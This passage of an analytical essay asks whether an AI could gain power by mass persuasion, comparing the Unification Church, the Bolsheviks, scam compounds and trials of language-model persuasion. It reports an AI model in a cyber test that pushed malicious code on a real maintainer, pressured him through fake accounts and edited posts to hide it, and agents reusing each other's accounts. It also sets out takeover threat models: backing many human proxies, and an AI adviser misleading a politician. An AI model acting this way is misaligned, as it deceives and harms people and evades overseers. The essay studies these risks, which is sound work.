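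The people who helped the church in South Korea have since been convicted or removed from office. Kweon lost his seat in July 2026 when the Supreme Court upheld his two-year sentence. The court also upheld sentences of five years for Jeon and eighteen months for Yun, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court upholds prison terms for shaman, ex-Unification Church official* (2026). Parliament impeached Yoon after he declared martial law in December 2024, and he was later removed from office. An appeals court sentenced his wife to four years for taking the church's gifts and for other offences, according to The New Indian Express' *Seoul court sentences Unification Church leader Hak Ja Han to two years* (2026).

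### Why it got no further

One possible explanation is that the church had modest aims. Most of what it is known to have asked for in 2022 would have helped its projects and events, and a church can flourish without governing anyone. But modest aims do not fit Moon's earlier ambitions or his South Korean followers' attempt to win power directly. In 2008 a party linked to the church ran candidates across the country in the parliamentary election and won about 1% of the party vote and no seats. The church may have asked politicians for small favours because it had learned that it could not get more.

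That result suggests that the church had too few followers, and the same seems true in Japan. Duval, who is sympathetic to the church, credits it with hundreds of thousands of believers there. Even 500,000 believers would average only about 1,700 in each of the 289 districts that elect a single member to the lower house. Sergei Mavrodi had roughly twenty times as many shareholders in the district that elected him.

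Soka Gakkai, a Japanese Buddhist lay organisation that claims more than 8 million households, shows what a religious movement with a larger following can do. In 1964 it founded a party called Komeito, which won millions of votes at each national election and was the LDP's coalition partner for most of the period from 1999 to 2025. Komeito had ministers and real influence over policy, though it never led a government. The two movements differ in many other ways, including their reputations, but the contrast is what we would expect if the size of its following were the main limit on the Unification Church.

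The church's numbers stayed small partly because it asked so much of people. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied about a thousand people who attended its residential workshops around London in 1979. Roughly 90% of them did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years. Fewer than one in twenty stayed longer than that, even though all of them had been interested enough to give up a weekend. This is evidence against the popular idea that the church could brainwash anyone who attended. It also suggests that persuading people to devote themselves to a cause is hard, even for a patient organisation that can talk to them face to face for days.

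The church depended on patrons because it had few followers. A group that can't win many seats has to work through politicians who can, and they will help only while the group does them more good than harm. A few volunteers or a small donation is worth having in an ordinary year. Yoon won the presidency by fewer than 250,000 votes, so his allies might have valued the support of even a small church. But no politician needed the church enough to defend it once it had become a liability.

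Exposure explains when the church lost its influence better than it explains why that influence was so small. The Japanese press had been attacking the church's sales since 1986, but politicians kept attending its events for another 35 years, until a former prime minister was murdered. In South Korea, the special counsel began work only after Yoon's fall. Secrecy might have preserved the church's access for longer, but its party would still have won only 1% of the vote.

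This case gives the objection limited support. Patience and central coordination probably helped the church keep its access for decades, which a gang of spammers could not have done. But the church did not clearly get further than Mavrodi, who had little patience. It seems to have been held back by the lack of a large following, which it did not gain just by wanting power.

An AI might be able to recruit faster than the church, whose members had to find people and spend time with them. Copies of an AI could hold millions of conversations at once. If an AI persuaded a million people to spend a weekend with it and kept one in twenty-five as committed followers, it would have 40,000. But it might not find a million people as interested as those who went to the London workshops, and its followers would probably be scattered across many countries. It would still need something for them to do that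 did not depend on outvoting everyone else.

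## The Bolsheviks, an organised minority that took a state

The Unification Church wanted power and could wait for it, but it had too few followers to win elections. The Bolsheviks, a Russian Marxist party led by Vladimir Lenin, also lost a national election by a wide margin but ruled Russia anyway. They are the best example for the objection. They wanted the whole state, and many of them had gone to prison or into exile for pursuing it.

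Macmillan's *Lenin and the Bolshevik Revolution* traces the party to a 1903 congress in London, where the Russian Marxists split over Lenin's demand for a small, disciplined organisation. In March 1917, he and nearly all the other leading Bolsheviks were still living abroad or in the remotest parts of Russia, but they overthrew the government less than eight months later.

The Bolsheviks had little to do with the fall of the tsar. In February 1917, in the third year of a disastrous war, workers in the capital, Petrograd, rebelled and the soldiers joined them. The revolt surprised most professional revolutionaries. A Provisional Government took over until the country could elect a Constituent Assembly. Workers and soldiers also elected councils called soviets, and the Petrograd Soviet could in effect veto the government's decisions.

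### How small the minority was

Nobody knows exactly how many members the party had. The official Soviet figure for the start of 1917 is 23,600, but In Defence of Marxism, a Marxist website, gives 8,000. A week before the seizure of power in October, the party organiser Yakov Sverdlov told the Central Committee that membership had reached about 400,000. He was supporting Lenin's plan for an immediate uprising, so he had a reason to exaggerate. A Soviet article that the US State Department summarised in 1947 put the figure on the eve of the revolution at 240,000. The party's statisticians later calculated that it had only 115,000 members in January 1918. Local branches kept poor records, and many people who signed up did nothing more.

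Even 400,000 Bolsheviks would have been less than one in 200 of the roughly 85 million people entitled to vote that year. MMM's investors were a much larger share of Russia's population in 1994. Most of the Bolsheviks had also joined very recently. By October, perhaps a tenth of them had belonged to the party before the tsar fell, so only about 20,000 people had shown the patience that is important to the objection.

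Voting for the Constituent Assembly began 18 days after the Bolsheviks took power. They won about 10.7 million votes, or 23%, and 183 of the 767 seats. The Socialist Revolutionaries, whose support came mainly from peasants, won 38% and 324 seats. These counts are incomplete because some districts never finished voting or counting. Lenin put his party's share at 25%, based on 54 districts. Historians' estimates of turnout range from 55% to 64%. The Assembly met for 13 hours in January 1918 before the Bolsheviks dissolved it.

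The Bolsheviks' quarter of the vote helped them much more than it would have if spread evenly across the country, because their voters were concentrated in strategically useful places. The party came first in Petrograd and Moscow, and it won about 42% of the military vote, with outright majorities in the Baltic Fleet and on the Northern and Western Fronts. In *The Constituent Assembly Elections and The Dictatorship of the Proletariat*, Lenin attributed the Bolshevik victory to the support of most of the working class and almost half of the armed forces, and to far superior strength in the decisive places at the decisive moment.

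### The soldiers in Petrograd

According to *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power*, 215,000 to 300,000 soldiers were stationed in and around Petrograd in February 1917, and perhaps 150,000 by the autumn. Most were poorly trained wartime recruits who above all wanted to stay away from the front. The tsar's police had disintegrated, so the government depended on these soldiers to keep order. It had also promised not to disarm or move the units that had joined the revolution.

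All the main parties wanted the garrison's support, but the Bolsheviks worked much harder for it. They organised cells down to company level, opened a soldiers' club and published a soldiers' newspaper that soon had a circulation of 50,000, half of it in the garrison. The paper, which soldiers often wrote themselves, demanded immediate peace and land for the peasants, and attacked every plan to send troops from Petrograd to the front. This mass persuasion mostly told soldiers what they already thought, which is the kind Mercier expects to work.

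On 3 July a machine-gun regiment with orders to send men to the front started an armed uprising, with the help of Bolsheviks in its ranks. The Central Committee thought it was too early for an uprising and joined reluctantly. Almost no troops in the city would defend the government at first, but several regiments also ignored the Bolsheviks' appeals to join the uprising. Some of these neutral regiments took the government's side after news that loyal troops were on their way and the release of evidence supposedly showing that Lenin was a German agent. Lenin went into hiding, and many leading Bolsheviks went to jail.

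The government did not finish suppressing the Bolsheviks. It planned to remove 100,000 unreliable soldiers from the garrison, but most commanders at the front did not want them. It never put any of the arrested Bolsheviks on trial. When General Kornilov attempted a right-wing coup in late August, the government needed help so badly that it released Bolshevik prisoners and allowed their supporters to have weapons. Soldiers came to see the Bolsheviks as the revolution's main defenders, and the party soon won a majority in the Petrograd Soviet. Lenin contributed little to this because he was too far away, and many of his instructions arrived too late to matter, as the blog Resolute Reader (2025) points out.

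In October the government again ordered much of the garrison to prepare for the front. The Petrograd Soviet set up a Military Revolutionary Committee, officially to organise the city's defence. The Bolsheviks controlled the committee, but its first chairman came from another party because they wanted it to look independent. By 23 October almost the whole garrison had agreed to ignore any order that the committee had not countersigned. Early the next morning the prime minister, Alexander Kerensky, closed two Bolshevik newspapers. The committee's forces reopened them and occupied the telephone exchange, the railway stations and the state bank. On the night of the 25th they arrested the government's ministers in the Winter Palace.

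The Bolsheviks did deceive people. They presented each step as a defence of the Soviet because they knew few soldiers would act for the party alone. One local organiser reported in mid-October that people in his district would come out against the government if the Soviet asked, but that few would do so for the party. Most of the soldiers did not want a purely Bolshevik government. But the deception was about who would rule afterwards. The soldiers' main grievance was real, since Kerensky was trying to send them to the front.

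The garrison helped the Bolsheviks mostly by doing nothing. Sailors and armed workers were more reliable in a fight. *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power* concludes that a few disciplined, well-armed units on the government's side might have stopped the Bolsheviks, but by October Kerensky had almost none.

### How much Lenin controlled

Jacobin's *How the Bolsheviks Won* (2017) describes the two main traditions in histories of the Bolshevik takeover. Soviet historians saw a popular uprising led by a highly disciplined party, while Western historians more often saw a lucky accident or a coup by a small group of conspirators with little public support. The American historian Alexander Rabinowitch (2010) thinks neither account fits. In the party's records he found an open, fairly decentralised organisation whose programme was immensely popular in Petrograd and whose leaders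 often ignored Lenin.

The Bolsheviks were sometimes right to disobey Lenin. In mid-September he wrote letters from hiding demanding that they overthrow the government at once. According to its minutes, the Central Committee voted to keep one copy of each letter and to prevent any action in the streets. Rabinowitch believes an uprising at that point would have ended in a worse defeat than the one in July, and Stalin later said Lenin had admitted his mistake. On 10 October the Central Committee voted for an uprising, by ten to two. But when organisers from 19 parts of the city's party reported five days later, only eight of them thought the masses were ready to fight.

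The party's coordination was therefore looser than the objection suggests, which helped it. Copies of one AI might be easier to coordinate, but if they all shared the same judgement, they would also share its errors, and none of them would hold back a mistaken instruction the way the party's leaders held back Lenin's letters.

Lenin made the most difference at the end. A national congress of soviets was due to open on 25 October, and a large majority of its delegates wanted a socialist government, which would almost certainly have been a coalition of several parties. Rabinowitch argues that Lenin insisted on attacking before the congress opened to prevent such a coalition. After the attack, the other socialists would no longer cooperate. Even the Bolsheviks' closest allies refused at first to join the government, and Lenin formed a cabinet of Bolsheviks alone.

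Lenin's refusal to share power is the best evidence in this case for the objection. Kerensky's government would probably have fallen within days whatever Lenin did, but someone who only wanted peace or land reform could have accepted a coalition and stopped there. Because Lenin wanted his party to rule alone, it took all of the power instead of a large share. That power was not yet decisive, since the Bolsheviks still had to win a civil war that lasted until early 1921.

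The case also weakens the claim that fear of prison explains why scammers stay out of politics. The Bolsheviks had at least as much to fear as a fraudster does. In Carlsmith's formula, their ambition (*A*) outweighed the very severe consequences of failure (*F*).

### Backing several people and waiting

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* uses Lenin as one of the examples behind its plan for an AI to back many human proxies. The AI might not have to wait long for a crisis. The author argues that a stable society can be destabilised, that much of Leninism is advice on how to do this, and that AI will probably cause crises anyway, for example by putting many people out of work. One could object that even dictators have to work within limits set by others. The author replies that Stalin still had enough control to get a nuclear bomb built, and that this much control would be enough for an AI.

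Backing more proxies greatly improves the AI's odds if each proxy's chances are independent of the others'. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI backs 100 people who each have a 1% chance of taking over a state. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But proxies in the same country mostly need the same crisis. If the chance of a crisis as deep as Russia's is 5% in a given decade, and nobody can succeed without one, then the AI's chance in that country is at most 5% even with a thousand proxies. It would do better to spread them across countries. With 20 countries whose crises were independent, the chance of at least one crisis would be about 64%. The AI would then have to accept whichever country fell into crisis, and that might be a small, ruined state that gave it far less than decisive power.

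Each extra proxy can also expose the AI. If each of the 100 had a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be about 87%. The events of July 1917 suggest how voters or soldiers might react. Germany had let Lenin cross its territory on his way home, so the charge that he was a German agent was easy to believe, and it helped turn neutral regiments against him. The anger faded within weeks, so a proxy might recover from exposure, but an AI might not get another chance if its overseers found out what it was doing.

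Germany's experience also illustrates the problem of loyalty. Germany and Lenin both had reason to want Russia out of the war, but Lenin also hoped that a revolution in Russia would set off one in Germany.

The Bolsheviks' record does not support the idea that a power-seeker can create an opening at will. They did not cause the war or the February revolution. Kornilov, by attempting a coup, and Kerensky, by trying to move the garrison, did more than Lenin to create the opening in October. When the Bolsheviks' own supporters tried to force a change of power in July, they failed. By October the party had become more careful, and its agitation had helped to weaken discipline in the barracks. But its aims and most of its leaders were the same as in July, and the biggest change was that the government had run out of soldiers willing to defend it.

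### Luck and political talent

The events of 1917 give some support to the friend in the forum post, who thinks that people compete for power efficiently and that society resists anyone who grabs at it. Parties did compete for the support of the soldiers, most of whom were peasants. The Socialist Revolutionaries started with more of it but lost it because they stood by the war, and the Bolsheviks were the only major party that had not. So a valuable opportunity lay open for months because no other large party would accept immediate peace. Society also resisted the Bolsheviks, effectively in July but hardly at all in October. The friend's view fits a working state much better than a collapsing one, and most states are working at any given time.

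Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who has written about AI and persuasion, doubts that extraordinary political talent exists. He observes that famous leaders rose to power only once or twice, and that there are no good examples of one who did it repeatedly in different political environments. He suspects that most of them were the right person in the right place. A strong chess player consistently beats a weak one, but politics is noisy and people resist manipulation, so the best politician may be only a little better than a good one. He adds that skill in sales matters up to a fairly low level, after which success depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

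Repeated success is a harsh test, because someone who has taken a state usually stays there. Lenin governed until illness stopped him and had no reason to try to take power in another country. His judgement during 1917 is a fairer test, and by that test he was a very good politician who needed colleagues to restrain him. In June he correctly warned that an uprising would be premature. In September he demanded one that would probably have failed, and in October he saw that attacking before the congress would keep the other parties out.

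If Oldenziel is right, an AI would gain little by being a better politician than Lenin. That would hurt an AI that relied on one brilliant campaign much more than it would hurt the plan with many proxies, which depends on the number of attempts. The plan's chances would then depend on how often openings occur, and we can't estimate that from the Bolsheviks' success without also counting the parties that waited and failed.

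### What the party had besides its message

An AI could match the Bolsheviks' numbers in February 1917. In the example based on the church's workshops, it kept more committed followers than the party probably had in all of Russia. But the Bolsheviks' members already worked side by side in factories and barracks, and the older ones had stayed with the party through years of arrests. They argued with Lenin constantly, but they were disciplined in the sense that they kept working for the cause even when it meant great hardship. Deception is a poor way to get people like that. Most Bolsheviks knew what they had joined, whereas many of Mavrodi's investors turned on him once he broke his promise.

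The Bolsheviks also had armed men near the seat of government. An AI could write to every soldier in a capital city, but it would have to offer them something they wanted as much as the Petrograd garrison wanted to avoid the front, and few soldiers in peacetime want anything that badly from a stranger.

Above all, the Bolsheviks faced a government that could no longer command its own army. Kerensky's troops deserted him mainly because he kept fighting a war they hated, and Bolshevik propaganda alone could not have made them desert. An AI that relied on people to do its fighting would face the same obstacle. It could wait longer than Lenin did for a government to weaken, provided that its overseers did not replace it first, but a government with a few loyal regiments could still stop its followers.

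## Language models in the scammer's role

People ran all the operations described so far, and relying on other people caused some of their difficulties. Scam compounds have to house, feed and guard thousands of workers. Staff run off with the money, and a fraudster who spends an hour on one victim can't spend it on another. An AI might avoid many of these problems, but it would still have to deal with the same public. Researchers have begun to measure how people respond when a language model talks to them.

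### Language models in the scam compounds

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

The insiders described a strict division of labour. Ordinary workers sent the first messages, dropped anyone who seemed poor or suspicious, and spent weeks gaining the trust of the rest. Senior staff then took over to get the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, mostly by text and from scripts. A language model could plausibly do most of this work, though the percentage may be different elsewhere.

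Language models already do some of the scammer's work. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day. They pasted in a victim's messages and copied out a reply, or had the model translate their own draft and make it sound more upper-class. A few operations were testing whether one worker could use a model to keep up several conversations at once. None knew of a scam that ran from start to finish without people. The main reason the insiders gave was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. Gressel and colleagues expect that to change as models get cheaper and police raid more compounds.

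Automation would also make a large scam easier to hide and less dependent on political protection. If software replaced most of a compound's workers, the rest might fit in a few flats. The operation would still have to launder its money, and its victims could still complain.

### A week of chatting with a stranger

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could win trust as well as a person can. They asked volunteers from a university and its networks to chat with two strangers on WhatsApp for seven days, and required them to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought the study was about how people form relationships online, and did not know that one of the strangers was a program.

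The program used two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It waited before replying, split long answers into short messages, added typing errors and went offline at night. The researchers had instructed it not to reveal that it was an AI. The human strangers were recruits from the university who had six hours of training in scammers' methods. The program and the recruits followed similar seven-day plans for building trust.

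The 22 people who finished the study trusted the program more than the human, on a score that combined three questionnaires (p = 0.007). They also sent the program 70% to 80% of their messages. Several briefly suspected it was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. The program persuaded 46% of participants and the human persuaded 18%, or about ten people and four. With numbers this small, the strength of the evidence depends on whether the same people complied with both requests. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the program, two equally persuasive partners would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. If none of the four did, the figure would be about 18%. The program recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, so some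 participants may simply have preferred the program's app.

The human partners were also weaker competition than real scammers, who have months of practice and may face violence if they miss a quota. The researchers required participants to keep talking, whereas most of a scammer's targets can stop replying at any time. Even so, ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out for lack of time or interest.

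The trial didn't test the final stage of the scam, because asking participants for money would have been unethical. The compounds still leave that stage to their most skilled people. Installing an app on a friend's advice is closer to running Storm's postcard program than to sending $70,000 to a stranger. The trial is decent evidence that a model can befriend people who have agreed to chat, but it is weak evidence about what the model could then get them to do.

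Gressel and colleagues also ran 250 invented romance-baiting conversations through three commercial filters for harmful messages. The filters did not correctly identify any of them, because the messages were friendly. The few remarks they flagged were innocent. Spam filters had a much easier task with Storm, which sent near-identical messages to millions of people.

### Trials of political persuasion

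Other researchers have tested whether models can change people's political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports one of the largest trials, in which people in the UK rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model that argued for one side. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and a written message from the same model moved them roughly 7. The difference was 2.94 points, or 41%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues reported in *Nature* the same year that conversations with a model can also shift voters' preferences.

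*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with increasingly skilled humans. Participants chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes about a policy question. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the questions, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in agreement, compared with people who chatted about a non-political topic.

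| Persuader | Change in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13 to 14 |

The models won by writing more, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were very bad at noticing when their partner was making things up, so an AI trying to deceive people would lose little by lying.

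When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect had worn off. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Models can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with a model made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most action, so a model that changes someone's mind may still not get them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to a model raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years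 raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

These results weaken the claim that audiences resist all persuaders about equally. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with at most 34% for any group of human persuaders. But signing a petition or giving away part of a bonus is a small sacrifice, and a power-seeker would need people to keep helping long after the conversation. An AI could talk to them every week, which might stop the effect from fading if they kept replying.

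### Persuasion by an assistant people already use

An AI assistant that millions of people consult would seem to give a propagandist their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with their own assistant in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid 3,160 American voters to use the assistant and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

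The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A comparison group used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, the secret campaign would have shifted about 1% of the vote and the open conversation about 21%.

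One reason for the difference was that basic income seldom came up. The researchers had chosen the subject because it relates to everyday worries about work and money, and they added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, the assistant mentioned it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users in the group never saw a mention. Those who did see one moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, which suggests that a passing remark is less persuasive than an argument.

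Pushing harder would have increased the risk of discovery. Users with the persuasive assistant were already somewhat more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. The assistant would have had even fewer chances to persuade users on a subject such as abortion. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude, showing that only about one in 200 American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in late September 2026, even with midterm elections weeks away.

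The trial was limited because the instructions told the assistant to be subtle, the participants knew they were in a study, and it lasted only four weeks. A company could also train a model to persuade instead of just giving it instructions. But the result is good evidence that attention remains a bottleneck even for an AI that people use every day, because the users paid attention to the assistant but hardly ever to the subject it was meant to discuss.

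### The trusted adviser

This bottleneck might disappear if the AI's target asked it about politics all day. The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a persuasive AI would be more like a trusted adviser than the salesman people imagine, and that its client would be right to believe it in most cases.

The essay's main example is a busy politician whose AI wrongly reports that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining him. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, so he has learned to listen to it. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think-tank report criticises the adviser's record, and angry emails arrive from constituents. These events seem to confirm the AI's claim, but the AI contributed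 to all of them. When the politician asks for evidence in the adviser's favour, the AI picks the weakest.

The politician does not have to be gullible for this to work. The AI's record gives him a reason to believe whatever it tells him next, and if he insisted on checking everything, he would work more slowly than rivals who didn't. The AI may not need to lie much, since it can choose which facts to show him. The author thinks it could convince people of things slightly beyond what they would normally accept, but not of something like 1 + 1 = 3.

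The essay considers three objections. The first is that governments might be slow to adopt AI, but in January 2026 the US defence secretary announced plans to put leading models on every Pentagon network. The second is that people might be stubborn, but they tend to believe sources that have served them well. The third is that someone might expose the lie, but the AI may control which messages reach the politician, and people often hold on to false beliefs even when others try to correct them.

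A second AI could expose the first, but only if it were inclined to and someone had put it in a position to check the first one's work. Even then, the politician might dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary mistake. The author acknowledges assuming a bad situation, in which developers can't train the deception out, different AIs may work together and nobody has taken precautions. Possible precautions include having AIs with conflicting goals check each other and preventing copies of one AI across a government from sharing a memory.

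The argument is plausible and fits Mercier's account of how people decide whom to believe, since an AI with a long record of good advice would seem both knowledgeable and well-meaning. But there is little direct evidence for it. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, people who trusted the assistant moved more than people who didn't (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody has tested an AI that gives someone good advice for years and then lies about something important.

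If the argument is right, the record of scams matters much less. An AI that advised a few ministers or generals would not need a high compliance rate among millions of strangers. But the officials would still hold the power and could stop using the AI. A politician who dismissed a good adviser because of one lie might never discover the lie. An AI that wanted control of the state, though, would have to mislead many officials for a long time, and each new lie could lead someone to recheck the earlier ones.

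### Are the best cult leaders a ceiling?

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that anyone could be much better at creating a cult than the best cult leaders in history. On this view, an AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but it is far from clear that it could create a "super-cult" that attracted people who normally have no interest in cults.

Scott Alexander, another blogger, replied that the most extreme case observed is seldom the limit of what is possible. Someone in ancient Athens, for example, might have thought that nothing could get much colder than the weather there. Alexander also thinks Hubbard looks like the upper limit only because we stop calling movements cults when they are more successful than his. Alexander's examples of more successful leaders are Muhammad and Hitler, who joined a party of 55 members and ruled Germany within about fifteen years.

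The trials support Alexander only for short text conversations, where the models were more persuasive than the best humans tested. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasiveness of 275 individual humans in their first two studies, and the best was about 4 points behind the models. But the models' advantage came from writing quickly, which may not help much in persuading someone to give up a career for a cause. Most people who attended the Unification Church's workshops in London declined to join, even after days of personal attention.

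Alexander's examples are also weaker than they look, because neither man relied on persuasion alone. Muhammad led an army, and Hitler's speeches seem to have won him few votes. Nostalgebraist's doubt therefore seems reasonable for people who don't want what a movement offers. It is less reassuring about how many followers an AI could gather, because an AI with only Hubbard's talent could talk to everyone on earth who might be open to joining, which Hubbard never could. It would then have a very large cult, but Hubbard's followers never brought him close to controlling a state, and it is unclear how many more he would have needed.

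### A model that deceived a software maintainer

In all these trials, researchers told the models to persuade people. In July 2026 a model tried to deceive real people without any such instruction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI models could break into computer networks. It asked them to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, gave them internet access, and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous behaviour. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

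AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst case. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It then created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

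A mistake in some of the institute's instructions made the task look impossible within the rules. This probably encouraged the model to look for other ways to complete it, but the mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, since the model also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

The model may also have thought that the maintainer was part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated this for AISI by replaying the situation in a simulation. They added more and more evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. As they did, Mythos 5 became more likely to answer, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every case when they let it continue the task with the same notes. Its reasoning often included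 poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and often did not mention possible harm at all.

Most of the other models in the investigation behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that newer Claude models began the attack far less often in Anthropic's replays. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

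Mythos 5 deceived a person to finish an exercise that people had given it, not to make money or gain power, and there is no sign that it had any further goal. The incident therefore does not fit the pattern of a profit-seeking scam. It is closer to Grace's example of a system that shrewdly pursues a narrow goal, and it suggests that an AI may deceive people even if it is not seeking control.

A person who was careful about code from strangers also stopped the attempt. AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Its staff took up to three days to notice the activity, which began on 25 July, but then shut down every run within an hour. Prince Group could allegedly pay officials to leave it alone, but an AI running on its overseers' computers would be easy to switch off once they noticed what it was doing.

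Some agents also cooperated in a crude way. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, along with instructions for using its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts, though the agents had not planned this together. This shows that separate runs of a model can build on each other's work without anyone recruiting or paying them.

### How the obstacles change for an AI

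The table lists the main obstacles the human operators faced and how each would probably change for an AI that had to work through people.

| Obstacle | For an AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of talking to each target | Reduced | A model can hold many conversations at once, so it can pursue people who are unlikely to comply. |
| Finding and controlling staff | Reduced | Copies of a model need no wages or guards and have less reason to cheat each other. |
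| Large sites that police can raid | Reduced | Software can replace most of the workers, though it still needs computers. |
| Persuading someone who is listening | Reduced | Models do better than expert humans in text conversations, but most of the effect fades within months. |
| Fear of prison | Reduced | Nobody can imprison an AI, though its overseers can shut it down or retrain it. |
| Getting people's attention | Mostly unchanged | People can ignore an AI as easily as a human stranger, and they rarely discuss politics with their assistants. |
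| Turning small favours into control | Unchanged | Votes still count in only one country, and soldiers and officials still have to change sides together. |
| Keeping human allies loyal | Unchanged | An ally who gains office has less need of the AI that helped. |
| Governments with loyal troops | Unchanged | An AI that relied on human followers would still need a crisis like the one in Russia in 1917. |
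| Discovery | Possibly worse | Overseers may be able to read everything a model writes and stop all its copies at once. |
| Errors of judgement | Possibly worse | Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake at the same time. |
| Organised resistance | Possibly worse | Websites may demand proof that users are human, and governments may use AI systems of their own to look for deception. |

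## How far the record of failure should change an estimate

The table compares the seven cases on the features that, according to the objection, explain why scammers lack power. The only AI is in the last row, and it tried to deceive one person rather than a large public.

| Case | Aim | Planning horizon | Coordination | Exposure to prosecution | Furthest point reached | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
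| Storm's spammers | Money | Short | One botnet among many rivals | Some, so they hid | A small business's income | Filters and indifference |
| Prince Group (as alleged) | Money | About ten years | Central, across 100 businesses | Low until 2025 | Access to officials | Foreign pressure and the loss of its protectors |
| Mavrodi's MMM | Money and immunity | Months | One man with millions of loosely connected investors | High, except while he held his seat | A seat in parliament | Debts to his own supporters |
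| Russia's contractors | Political results for a client | One contract at a time | Closely supervised staff | Low at home | A few rallies and a lot of press coverage | Audiences' resistance and quotas that rewarded volume |
| Unification Church | Influence, converts and money | Decades | Central | Low for decades, then high | Access to ruling parties | Too few followers, then the loss of its patrons |
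| Bolsheviks | The whole state | Years | Organised but argumentative | Very high | Control of Russia | Loyal troops in July 1917, nothing in October |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Finishing a test | One task | Later runs reused earlier accounts | None, but its overseers could shut it down | Fake identities that pressed one maintainer | A careful maintainer, then the shutdown |

### Which obstacles recur

Operators have often been short of committed people, whatever their goals. Storm's spammers, the Russian trolls and the Unification Church all won over very few of the people they reached. Mavrodi did better, but probably only among people who already had money in MMM. The Bolsheviks also had few members, but this mattered much less once the government had run out of soldiers.

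Operators with few followers also depended on people who already had power. Prince Group allegedly bribed officials, the church paid politicians, and the Russian contractors worked for the Kremlin. Patrons can end these arrangements when they become a nuisance, as happened to Chen and the church. Having few followers and depending on patrons are the best candidates for bottlenecks that apply to power-seeking in general.

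Other obstacles arose from a group's particular aim. Only operators selling illegal goods needed a bank willing to handle the payments, and only Mavrodi lost his followers because he owed them money. The contractors wasted much of their effort because their client paid for volume. Prosecution fits this pattern badly, because it threatened the Bolsheviks, who got furthest, and hardly threatened the trolls in St Petersburg.

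But few of these people tried to govern anything. The church's party ran candidates across South Korea in 2008, Mavrodi made a feeble attempt to run for president in 1996, and the Bolsheviks took over Russia. The other cases are evidence about what limits influence, but they don't include any failed attempts to take power.

### What ten failures would show

How much the record of failure should change an estimate depends heavily on how many scammers have tried to take over a state. Suppose, for illustration, that someone sees a 50% chance that a generic bottleneck stops everyone who relies on mass deception from doing so. If no scammer has ever tried, none would have succeeded with or without the bottleneck, so their failure is no evidence either way and the estimate should stay at 50%.

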